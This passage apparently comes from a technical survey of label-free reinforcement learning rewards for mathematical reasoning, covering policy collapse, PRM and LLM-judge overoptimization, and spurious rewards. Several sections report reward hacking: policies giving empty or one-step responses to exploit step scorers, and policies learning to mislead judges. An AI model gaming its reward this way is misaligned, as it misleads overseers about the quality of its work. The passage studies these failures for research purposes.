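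Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, expect voting to help as long as the majority answer is right more often than a single rollout. Training gradually removes this advantage. If the majority is right on 60% of problems and single rollouts are right 50% of the time, the policy can learn from the difference. Once all the rollouts agree, the two figures are equal and the policy can learn nothing more from the vote.

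### Small and large training sets

Collapse also depends on how many problems the policy trains on. He et al. drew random subsets of DAPO-17k, from 32 to 16,384 problems, and trained a policy on each with the majority-vote reward. Every run had 600 updates on 32 problems each, so the runs differed only in how many distinct problems they used. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the policy collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions with different random seeds, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did.

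The same held when the team trained and tested on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy rose and stayed up on both AMC and AIME, whereas in a run on all of DAPO-17k with the same batch size, it rose and then fell. This helps explain how TTRL could make 80 passes over 30 AIME problems without collapsing.

A small training set does not seem to need mostly correct labels to avoid collapse. The best evidence is the run by He and colleagues, described earlier, on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong. Even in the first updates, only one or two of the 32 majority votes were right at a time, yet the policy improved on other problems and did not collapse.

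He and colleagues think that a policy trained on a small set memorises answers to a few problems and otherwise stays as it was. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the starting policy was 0.057 for the 32-problem run and about twice that for the 512-problem run. This is only modest support, because the difference in divergence is small compared with the difference in outcome. They also measured it on the training problems, so it does not show how the policy changed elsewhere.

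Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The 32-problem run soon reached near-complete agreement on every problem, and GRPO makes no updates from groups whose answers all agree, so much of the later training may have changed the model very little.

### A bias that every problem strengthens

Neither the sharpening theorem nor a similar result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains why training on more problems should make collapse more likely. Ding attributes this effect to a bias common to all the problems, such as a preference for a particular number or format, which training on any of them can strengthen because they all update the same weights.

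In Ding's model each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy gives plus the probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, with

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v .$$

The term $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, $v$ is the shared bias, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the bias affects each problem. With three rollouts per problem, the majority-vote reward pushes $z_i$ by $F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1)$ on average. The push is towards whichever answer the policy already prefers. With $N$ problems and learning rate $\eta$, the combined effect is

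$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems. Each problem gets only a $1/N$ share of the training for itself, but $v$ collects a contribution from every problem.

Suppose the policy gives plus a probability of 62% on half the problems and 38% on the other half. The pushes on the shared bias are +0.058 and −0.058, so they cancel. If sampling noise then raises the probabilities slightly, to 65% and 40%, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047. These no longer cancel, so the bias towards plus grows.

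This continues only while the policy is undecided, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, greater confidence weakens the push and the bias dies away. The outcome is therefore a race between the problems settling on their own answers and the shared bias taking over. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, while the bias grows just as fast as before. Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems, above which the bias wins:

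$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, $a$ is the starting confidence (the size of $z_i$), and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest possible push. A policy can train safely on more problems if it starts more confident, and on fewer if the shared bias has a stronger influence. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

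Simulations of this model roughly matched the formula. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting probability of 62% for the preferred answer, the critical number was about 536. It fell to 189 when the policy started at 54% and rose to 8,740 when it started at 75%. No simulated policy that started above 79% collapsed. Because Ding chose the value of $\lambda$, the resemblance between the figure of 536 and He and colleagues' results is not evidence for the model.

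In Ding's experiments with small Transformers, one design cancelled any bias that affected all problems alike, and it collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back to this design, 335 of 336 runs collapsed, which is good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse. With an ordinary design, collapse became more common as the training set grew.

The theory was much less successful at forecasting which runs would fail. Ding's best method, which simulated training from measurements of the initial network, was right about the majority outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network that should almost never have collapsed did so in 17 of 42 runs. Ding attributes some of the other errors to changes during training in how strongly problems influence one another.

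Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and one prediction fits poorly with experiments on such models. In Ding's simulations, increasing the rollouts per problem from three to 16 raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557, which should make training safer. But He et al. found that more rollouts brought collapse sooner. Although Ding's result concerns whether a policy collapses and He et al.'s concerns how fast, Ding's model probably leaves out something important about real training.

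### The dispute over connecting words

An earlier explanation for the drop in accuracy is the loss of particular words. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH, using self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability as rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained heavily on mathematics, kept improving.

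They sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH-500 by whether they were right and whether they followed the required format.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The early gain came entirely from formatting. The policy solved no more problems after 20 updates than before, and after 40 it solved about 30 fewer. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in its own breakdown.)

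Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to less frequent use of connecting words such as "but", "wait" and "because". A policy is often uncertain at these words because the reasoning could go in several directions, so a reward for low entropy discourages them. With fewer such words, they argue, the policy rushes to a conclusion instead of reconsidering. The frequency of connecting words in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates.

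The loss of these words does not line up very well in time with the loss of accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, their frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.004 during the first 20 updates, when the number of right answers hardly changed. It fell only to 0.003 during the next 20, when the number of right answers dropped most. Zhang and colleagues reply that losing some of these words helps an underconfident policy finish its answer, and that losing more makes it overconfident. That is plausible, but they did not test it by preserving the words and checking whether accuracy still fell.

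He et al. raise another objection. In their experiments, base models collapsed sooner than fine-tuned ones, even though base models start with higher entropy. If high entropy supported good reasoning, the base models should have lasted longer. He et al. conclude that falling entropy is a result of sharpening and cannot by itself predict whether training will help.

However, He and colleagues made that comparison with the majority-vote reward, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. The two rewards may well damage a policy in different ways. The policy that answered 0 to its science questions still reasoned properly, so a loss of connecting words cannot explain its failure. That loss is a more plausible explanation when the reward applies to every token. The findings about entropy are also compatible. Zhang and colleagues found that high-entropy models gained more from confidence training,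 but a model can gain more at first and still collapse sooner.

### Remedies

Small training sets have the clearest support as a remedy, but they limit how much training the policy gets. Ding suggests splitting a large set into small chunks or starting with problems on which the policy is already confident, but has not tried either.

Another approach, used by CoReward, is to word each question in two ways to make agreement harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares this with ordinary majority voting. When three Qwen models were trained on MATH, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply, while the accuracy of votes across the two wordings stayed stable. However, a policy that gave the same answer to every question would still win both votes, so this method does not rule out the failure in Ding's theory.

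Ding tried to prevent that failure by adding a bonus for variety among the answers to different problems. Without the bonus, seven of eight Transformer runs collapsed to a single answer. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs collapsed, but accuracy still fell to chance. The networks gave a balanced mixture of answers that had little to do with the questions.

Lu and colleagues still base the reward on self-certainty but compare rollouts differently. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), ranks the tokens in each rollout from most to least certain, then computes the average certainty in each of ten 100-token windows spread across the ranking. One rollout beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, so extreme certainty about a few tokens cannot make up for low certainty elsewhere. A rollout that beats at least three-quarters of the others receives a reward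 of 1, and the rest receive 0. The method ignores rollouts shorter than 550 tokens and skips groups whose rewards are all equal.

The team trained three models on MATH for one pass, or 115 updates. Plain self-certainty did badly as a reward here. Qwen3-1.7B scored 73.4% on the MATH test problems after 30 updates and 0% after 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. The table shows average accuracy over 12 tests in mathematics and science. For every reward except SIF, the score comes from the version of the model that did best on labelled problems during training.

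| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty, best version | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote, best version | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF, final version | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| True answers, best version | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF's final checkpoint beat the best checkpoint from plain self-certainty on all three models, so a developer using SIF would have had less need to stop training at the right moment. On the two Qwen models, SIF also beat training on true answers. A confidence score can hardly contain more information about correctness than the answer key, so this result needs another explanation. The training settings may have suited true answers poorly, or SIF may help in some other way, perhaps through its minimum length.

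Two simpler changes did not prevent the collapse. When the two rollouts with the highest average self-certainty received a reward of 1, Qwen3-1.7B reached 75.9% after 20 updates but finished at 6.1%. Discarding 40% of rollouts at random slowed the collapse, but the model still finished at 15.1%. These results suggest that the comparison across windows matters, and that binary rewards or fewer training examples are not enough. But each result came from a single run, and the paper's runs with plain self-certainty vary widely, falling to 0% in one experiment and ending at 62.7% in another.

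It is also too early to say that SIF prevents collapse. Its rollout accuracy fell from 75.2% to 71.1% between the middle and the end of training. The decline was much gentler than with plain self-certainty, but the SIF run was only about a ninth as long as the run in which He and colleagues' most stable policy collapsed.

### Knowing when to stop

Stopping training early is an obvious remedy. Agarwal and colleagues chose the stopping point using a labelled validation set, which a developer with no labels cannot do.

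The simplest option is to fix the number of updates in advance, but the right number varies widely. Accuracy peaked after about 20 updates in Zhang and colleagues' runs, while collapse came after anywhere from 20 to 1,000 updates in He and colleagues' runs, depending on the settings. A developer who copies a published recipe has little reason to expect the same timing with a different model or set of problems.

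The reward rises in both good and bad runs, so a rising reward does not show that training is working. In He and colleagues' stable run on 32 problems, the vote reward approached 1 while the policy's true accuracy stayed high, but the reward was also 1 when the science policy answered 0 to every question.

Other measurements can detect some failures without labels. A sudden drop in solution length would reveal the problem with sequence probability, and a count of repeated phrases would reveal the problem with entropy. Checking for the same final answer across unrelated questions would have exposed the problem with the science policy. None of these checks would detect a policy that writes varied, normal-looking solutions but is wrong more often than before, as happened in Ding's runs with the variety bonus.

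A threshold on entropy or self-certainty is no easier to set. Lu et al. tried several rules that excluded rollouts beyond a limit, basing most of the limits on the values at which accuracy had begun to fall in an earlier run. Finding those values required labels, and the entropy rule still finished slightly below plain self-certainty, at 61.4% against 62.7%. He et al. compare base models by their "collapse step", which their formula defines as the update at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from true answers. Computing it therefore requires ground-truth labels, although He et al. describe it as needing none. A developer without labels cannot use it to decide when to stop training.

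A small labelled set is probably the best safeguard. With 200 problems and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a serious collapse but not a slight decline. Labelling 200 problems also takes far less work than labelling 17,000. In a field with no reliable answers, a developer could monitor the policy on labelled problems from a neighbouring field. That should reveal general failures such as endless repetition, but it could miss a decline that affects only the target field.

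## What happens when a policy is trained for long on a step scorer or judge

A PRM or separate judge stays fixed while the policy trains, but the policy's solutions gradually change and may stop resembling those the scorer learned from. Suppose a scorer rates one kind of wrong solution above correct ones, and the policy initially writes that kind once in 1,000 attempts. A test on 1,000 of these early solutions would include about one example, so the scorer could look almost perfect. But each update makes the wrong solution more common, and eventually the policy may write little else.

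### Rising scores and falling quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how training against a reward model affects models that follow instructions. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then trained a policy to raise the proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept rising, which they call overoptimization.

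If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gain in gold score roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. The whole gain is therefore gone when the policy has moved 2.72 times as far as the best stopping point. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping early.

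This fall in the true score requires errors that are not purely random, such as mistakes that get worse as the policy's outputs become less typical. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise were normally distributed with the same spread, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real on average. The true score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never decline.

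More training data for the scorer helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons the scorer was trained on, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 38%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit. A formula of this form closely fitted the experimental results, but the experiments selected or reweighted responses instead of using reinforcement learning.

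### Adding the step scores or taking the lowest

A policy trained on a PRM can also raise its reward by adding harmless steps that do not help solve the problem. This works if most steps score above zero, because in reinforcement learning a step usually gets credit for the sum of all rewards from that point on.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose a method called PURE that gives credit for the lowest score instead. They approximate the minimum by reweighting the scores,

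$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

and then adding them up as usual. With a small $T$, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. The table applies both rules to a wrong solution from one of their training runs, using their training value of $T = 0.1$ and leaving out the comparison with other rollouts. The first three steps only plan the work, and the first error is in step 5.

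| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit from the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit from the minimum | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Summing the step scores strongly rewards the planning steps and penalises the attempt to solve the problem, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything. Taking the minimum removes that incentive, and the policy cannot gain reward by adding filler steps. But the minimum also loses some of the advantage of scoring steps, because the sound steps before the error receive the same penalty as the error.

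Cheng and colleagues compared the sum and the minimum by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With the sum, the policy collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 its average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates and took about 30% as many updates as training with true answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

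The minimum only delayed the hacking. At about update 270, accuracy dropped sharply while the PRM's reward rose, because the policy had begun to give empty or irrelevant responses. This PRM scores each step without seeing what follows, so a step's score could not reflect whether a solution came after it. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually showed hacking. Taking the minimum may also encourage short responses, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In *PRISM*'s PRM-only run, the reward also rose while measured accuracy fell, but mainly because the policy had stopped boxing its answers.

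For this reason, Cheng and colleagues also gave the policy a reward for matching the true answer on a random tenth of the problems. An empty response cannot earn that reward. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests for the best saved version from each run.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| True answers to all problems | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
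| PRM alone | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, plus true answers to 10% | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The mixture did best on all three models, but its four-point advantage over the PRM alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes entirely from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. On the other four tests, the average difference is 0.6 points. The stronger reason to include the true answers is that they kept training stable.

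Even the mixture failed when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's reward. At about update 360, the policy began to produce some long, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers, and training collapsed within five updates. The answer check could not detect the repetition, and the PRM did not penalise it because its training data contained nothing similar.

### A PRM trained without labels

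Human labels did not protect the PRM from hacking, which raises the question of whether a scorer needs them. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare uPRM, their PRM trained without correctness labels, with a supervised PRM built from the same language model and solutions but with human labels. They planned 532 updates per run and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. If the policy hacked the reward, the table uses the last version saved before the hacking.

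| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| Supervised PRM | No usable version; collapsed at about update 30 | No usable version; collapsed before update 50 | 45.8; collapsed after several hundred updates |
| uPRM | 48.6; hacked from about update 100 | 54.3; completed training | 47.3; completed training |

uPRM did at least as well as true answers on average and lasted longer than the supervised PRM on every model. The policies also exploited the two PRMs in different ways. With the supervised PRM, they ended up giving almost empty responses. With uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped, which earned a high reward because the minimum of a single score is that score. Although the researchers call this milder, a policy that stops after one step still doesn't solve the problem.

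These failures were easy to detect without labels, because the reward and the distance from the starting policy jumped while the responses suddenly became much shorter.

Gadetsky and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for uPRM's greater resistance. Learning without labels may have kept it from fitting quirks in the human labels, or reinforcement learning may produce a more robust scorer than supervised training does. To separate these explanations, they used supervised training to build a new PRM from PRM800K solutions labeled by uPRM. Qwen2.5-7B trained on this PRM's scores no longer gave empty responses, but it still hacked the reward by putting the whole solution into a single step.

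This suggests that how a policy exploits a PRM depends more on the labels than on the training method. The paper doesn't explain what makes uPRM's labels better for this purpose. Perhaps a language model's labels are more uniform than human ones, so a PRM can learn them without relying on superficial features.

The comparison may also exaggerate the disadvantage of human labels. Cheng and colleagues' PRM, trained on human labels, lasted until update 270 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, far longer than Gadetsky and colleagues' supervised PRM on the same policy. The two PRMs started from different language models, and Cheng and colleagues used half the learning rate in their PRM-only runs. Either difference could affect when hacking begins.

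The two teams also disagree about mixing in true answers. Gadetsky and colleagues used them for 10% of problems, but this did not reliably delay hacking. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B exploited the supervised PRM sooner with the true answers than without them. A small share of true answers may help, but the share that worked with one PRM did not work with another.

### Judges that reason and judges that do not

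An LLM judge reads the whole response, so it can detect a missing solution. But LLM judges sometimes give credit to responses with almost no content, and the policy can learn to exploit less obvious weaknesses during training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, studied judges with a design similar to Gao and colleagues', over training runs of up to 1,200 updates. Their gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its grades, some with written reasoning and some without, then used these models as judges to train three policies. The tasks were general instructions, where the aim is a response people would prefer, rather than problems with right answers.

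Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked the reward. The training judge gave most of these policies close to the top score of 9, while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not prevent the decline either.

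For policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. But when the researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, they found it had learned to mislead judges instead of giving better answers. On a separate benchmark, its responses also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against this did not solve the problem.

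The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. When the researchers trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies trained against them no longer scored well with the gold judge. Imitation may make a small judge better at assessing responses, or it may pass on the gold judge's weaknesses, so that a policy that learns to fool the small judge also fools the gold judge. The misleading responses suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the result.

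The table shows how closely each judge agrees with the gold judge on a fixed test of 738 responses, where 100 is perfect agreement. It also shows how the gold judge rated the policies trained with that judge.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Gold judge's rating of policies after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
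| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The test scores did not predict how the gold judge would rate the trained policies. It gave low ratings to policies trained with the highest-agreement judge and high ratings to policies trained with one of the least accurate judges.

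### Judges on problems with right answers

Mathematics allows a clearer test, because researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on GSM8K, using eight frozen judges in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges had 0.6B to 8B parameters and answered yes or no without reasoning or seeing the correct answer. Most runs lasted 150 or 200 updates.

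No combination raised average accuracy on unseen problems by more than four points, although the judges accepted more and more answers. With a 3B judge, for example, the 0.5B policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The mistakes looked ordinary. In one solution that a 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

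The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points with true answers as the reward, so its lack of improvement under the judges was due to them. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with true answers, so its results are weaker evidence about the reward.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge did much better than Wang's small general models, but it was also larger and specially trained. Wang found that within each model family, the larger judge accepted a smaller share of the policy's wrong answers. But size was a poor predictor across families, because judges with 7B to 8B parameters from three developers varied widely in how much the policies could exploit them.

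Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B judge its own GSM8K answers and trained it to prefer those it approved. The answers had to fit a format that left no room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other developers also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Even when three models from different families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

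The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. A judge cannot approve more than 100% of answers, so its approval rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the policy's error rate. When Zhou allowed the policy to reason normally, it was right more than three-quarters of the time, and the approval rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. Strong results with a judge on easy problems are therefore weak evidence that the judge would stay reliable during training on hard ones.

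Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. Using this judge as the reward kept it from approving more wrong answers as training went on. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, just as rewarding the policy for matching a teacher's answer works only if the teacher can.

### What makes a scorer useful for training

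A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test can also be misleading before any hacking begins. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a scorer must rank the policy's likely outputs correctly and also give them clearly different scores, as measured by the variance of the scores.

Suppose a policy has three equally likely solutions to a problem. One scorer gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Both rank the solutions in the same order, so they are equally accurate, but the first scorer's variance is 400 times greater. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it is about seven times as long with the second scorer. The theorem covers ordinary policy-gradient training. GRPO divides by the standard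 deviation, which would enlarge the small differences, along with any noise in them.

In experiments, Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, was trained with several reward models whose scores had been put on the same scale. One artificial reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them nearly equal scores, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.51 with its accuracy on a standard collection of responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificial model. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

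Accuracy still matters, because a reward model that gives solutions clearly different scores but ranks them wrongly will quickly train the policy to prefer worse solutions. In longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models than with the gold reward, and it could decline. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one policy was not always the best for another.

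A scorer's test accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. A reward model trained only on responses from other models ranked 76% of pairs correctly in the standard collection but only 59% of pairs written by the policy itself. Policies trained with such reward models learned poorly and tended to hack the reward. Developers should therefore test a scorer on the policy's own rollouts, using problems with known answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also checks how often a judge gives the same score to different responses in a group, which requires no labels.

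Wang's results partly support testing a judge on the policy's own outputs. Judges that better separated the starting policy's right and wrong answers generally accepted fewer wrong answers later, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. But two judges that did almost equally well on this test differed when used to train the 1.5B policy. By updates 101 to 150, Qwen3-0.6B accepted 99% of wrong answers and Llama-3.2-3B accepted 91%.

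## How much of the gain comes from the base model

Accuracy can rise during training even if the reward teaches the policy no mathematics. The policy may just learn to put its answer where the grading program reads it. It may also sharpen, becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. It has gained a new ability only if it starts to solve problems it could not solve before.

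Researchers usually look for new ability by comparing pass@k before and after training, but the result depends on k. Suppose training raises a policy's chance of solving one problem from 1% to 10%, and another from 0.001% to 10%. Both problems show a large gain at k = 1, but only the second does at k = 1,000, because the untrained policy would almost always solve the first within 1,000 attempts.

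| Chance before training | Pass@16, before and after | Pass@1,024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% and 81% | 100% and 100% |
| 0.001% | 0% and 81% | 1% and 100% |

Both gains look like new ability with 16 samples, but 1,024 samples show that the gain on the first problem is sharpening. But a large k also rewards lucky guesses. A model that picked AIME answers at random from 0 to 999 would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts.

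Beating the base model's majority vote is weaker evidence of new ability. He et al. found that TTRL-trained policies beat it, and concluded that the policies could solve a broader range of problems. But suppose the base model gives the right answer 20% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. A majority vote over many samples picks the wrong answer, yet 16 samples include the right one 97% of the time. Sharpening could make that right answer the most common.

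### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 updates per run, changing only the reward between runs. One run assigned the reward by coin flip. Another used only problems on which the model's majority answer before training was wrong, and rewarded that wrong answer. A third rewarded any solution with something in the answer box. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

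| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Untrained model's majority answers | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answer in a box | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 15.3 points, while random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised it by 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, rewarding correct answers did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

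Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when rewarded for true answers, and the Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the Qwen2.5-Math models' existing tendency to solve problems with code. Before training with these rewards, the 7B model writes Python code and predicts its output in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it cannot run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Most of the rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% within 15 updates, and the random reward eventually raised it to 95.6%. On average, problems where the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement. With true answers, code later became less common as the model got better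 at reasoning in words, which suggests that training on true answers did more than increase the use of code.

A prompt can achieve much of this gain without training. The untrained model scored 64.4% when made to begin with "Let's solve this using Python". The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. In the follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to the task beat the default one by 19.4 points, almost as much as random rewards added. Code does not explain the whole gain, because the wrong-answer reward raised MATH-500 accuracy just as much when it excluded solutions containing Python.

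It is still puzzling that coin-flip rewards move the policy in a consistent direction, since random advantages average zero. The proposed explanation is GRPO's clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move while the policy makes several updates from the same rollouts. With a 20% limit, positive advantages stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by more than 20%, and negative advantages stop lowering it once it has fallen by more than 20%. Advantages that would move the probability back still have an effect.

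*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why clipping favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either one, so clipping can push it up or down. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can only push it up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already strongly prefers.

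When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain in 650 updates, though some runs improved by chance. The 2025 version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the 2026 revision attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping and says they do not reflect real improvements in capability.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

A model may also do well on a test because it has seen the problems before. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could complete the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems they completed. LiveMathBench is a set of problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models.

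| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. The evidence is very strong that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included many of these problems, and Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3. This affects much of the research on label-free rewards, which relies on Qwen models and on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. Memorization is less of a concern for results on Minerva Math. In *PRISM*, self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on that test from 12.1% to 36.8%. This gain is unlikely to come from remembered problems, though better formatting could explain part of it.

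It is less certain that contamination explains the gains from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Exact matches were too rare to learn from, so they gave partial credit for an answer $a$ close to the true answer $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

If the true answer is 10 and the model gives 10.5, the reward is $1 - 0.25 - 0.025 = 0.725$. Training with this reward steadily improved the model until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

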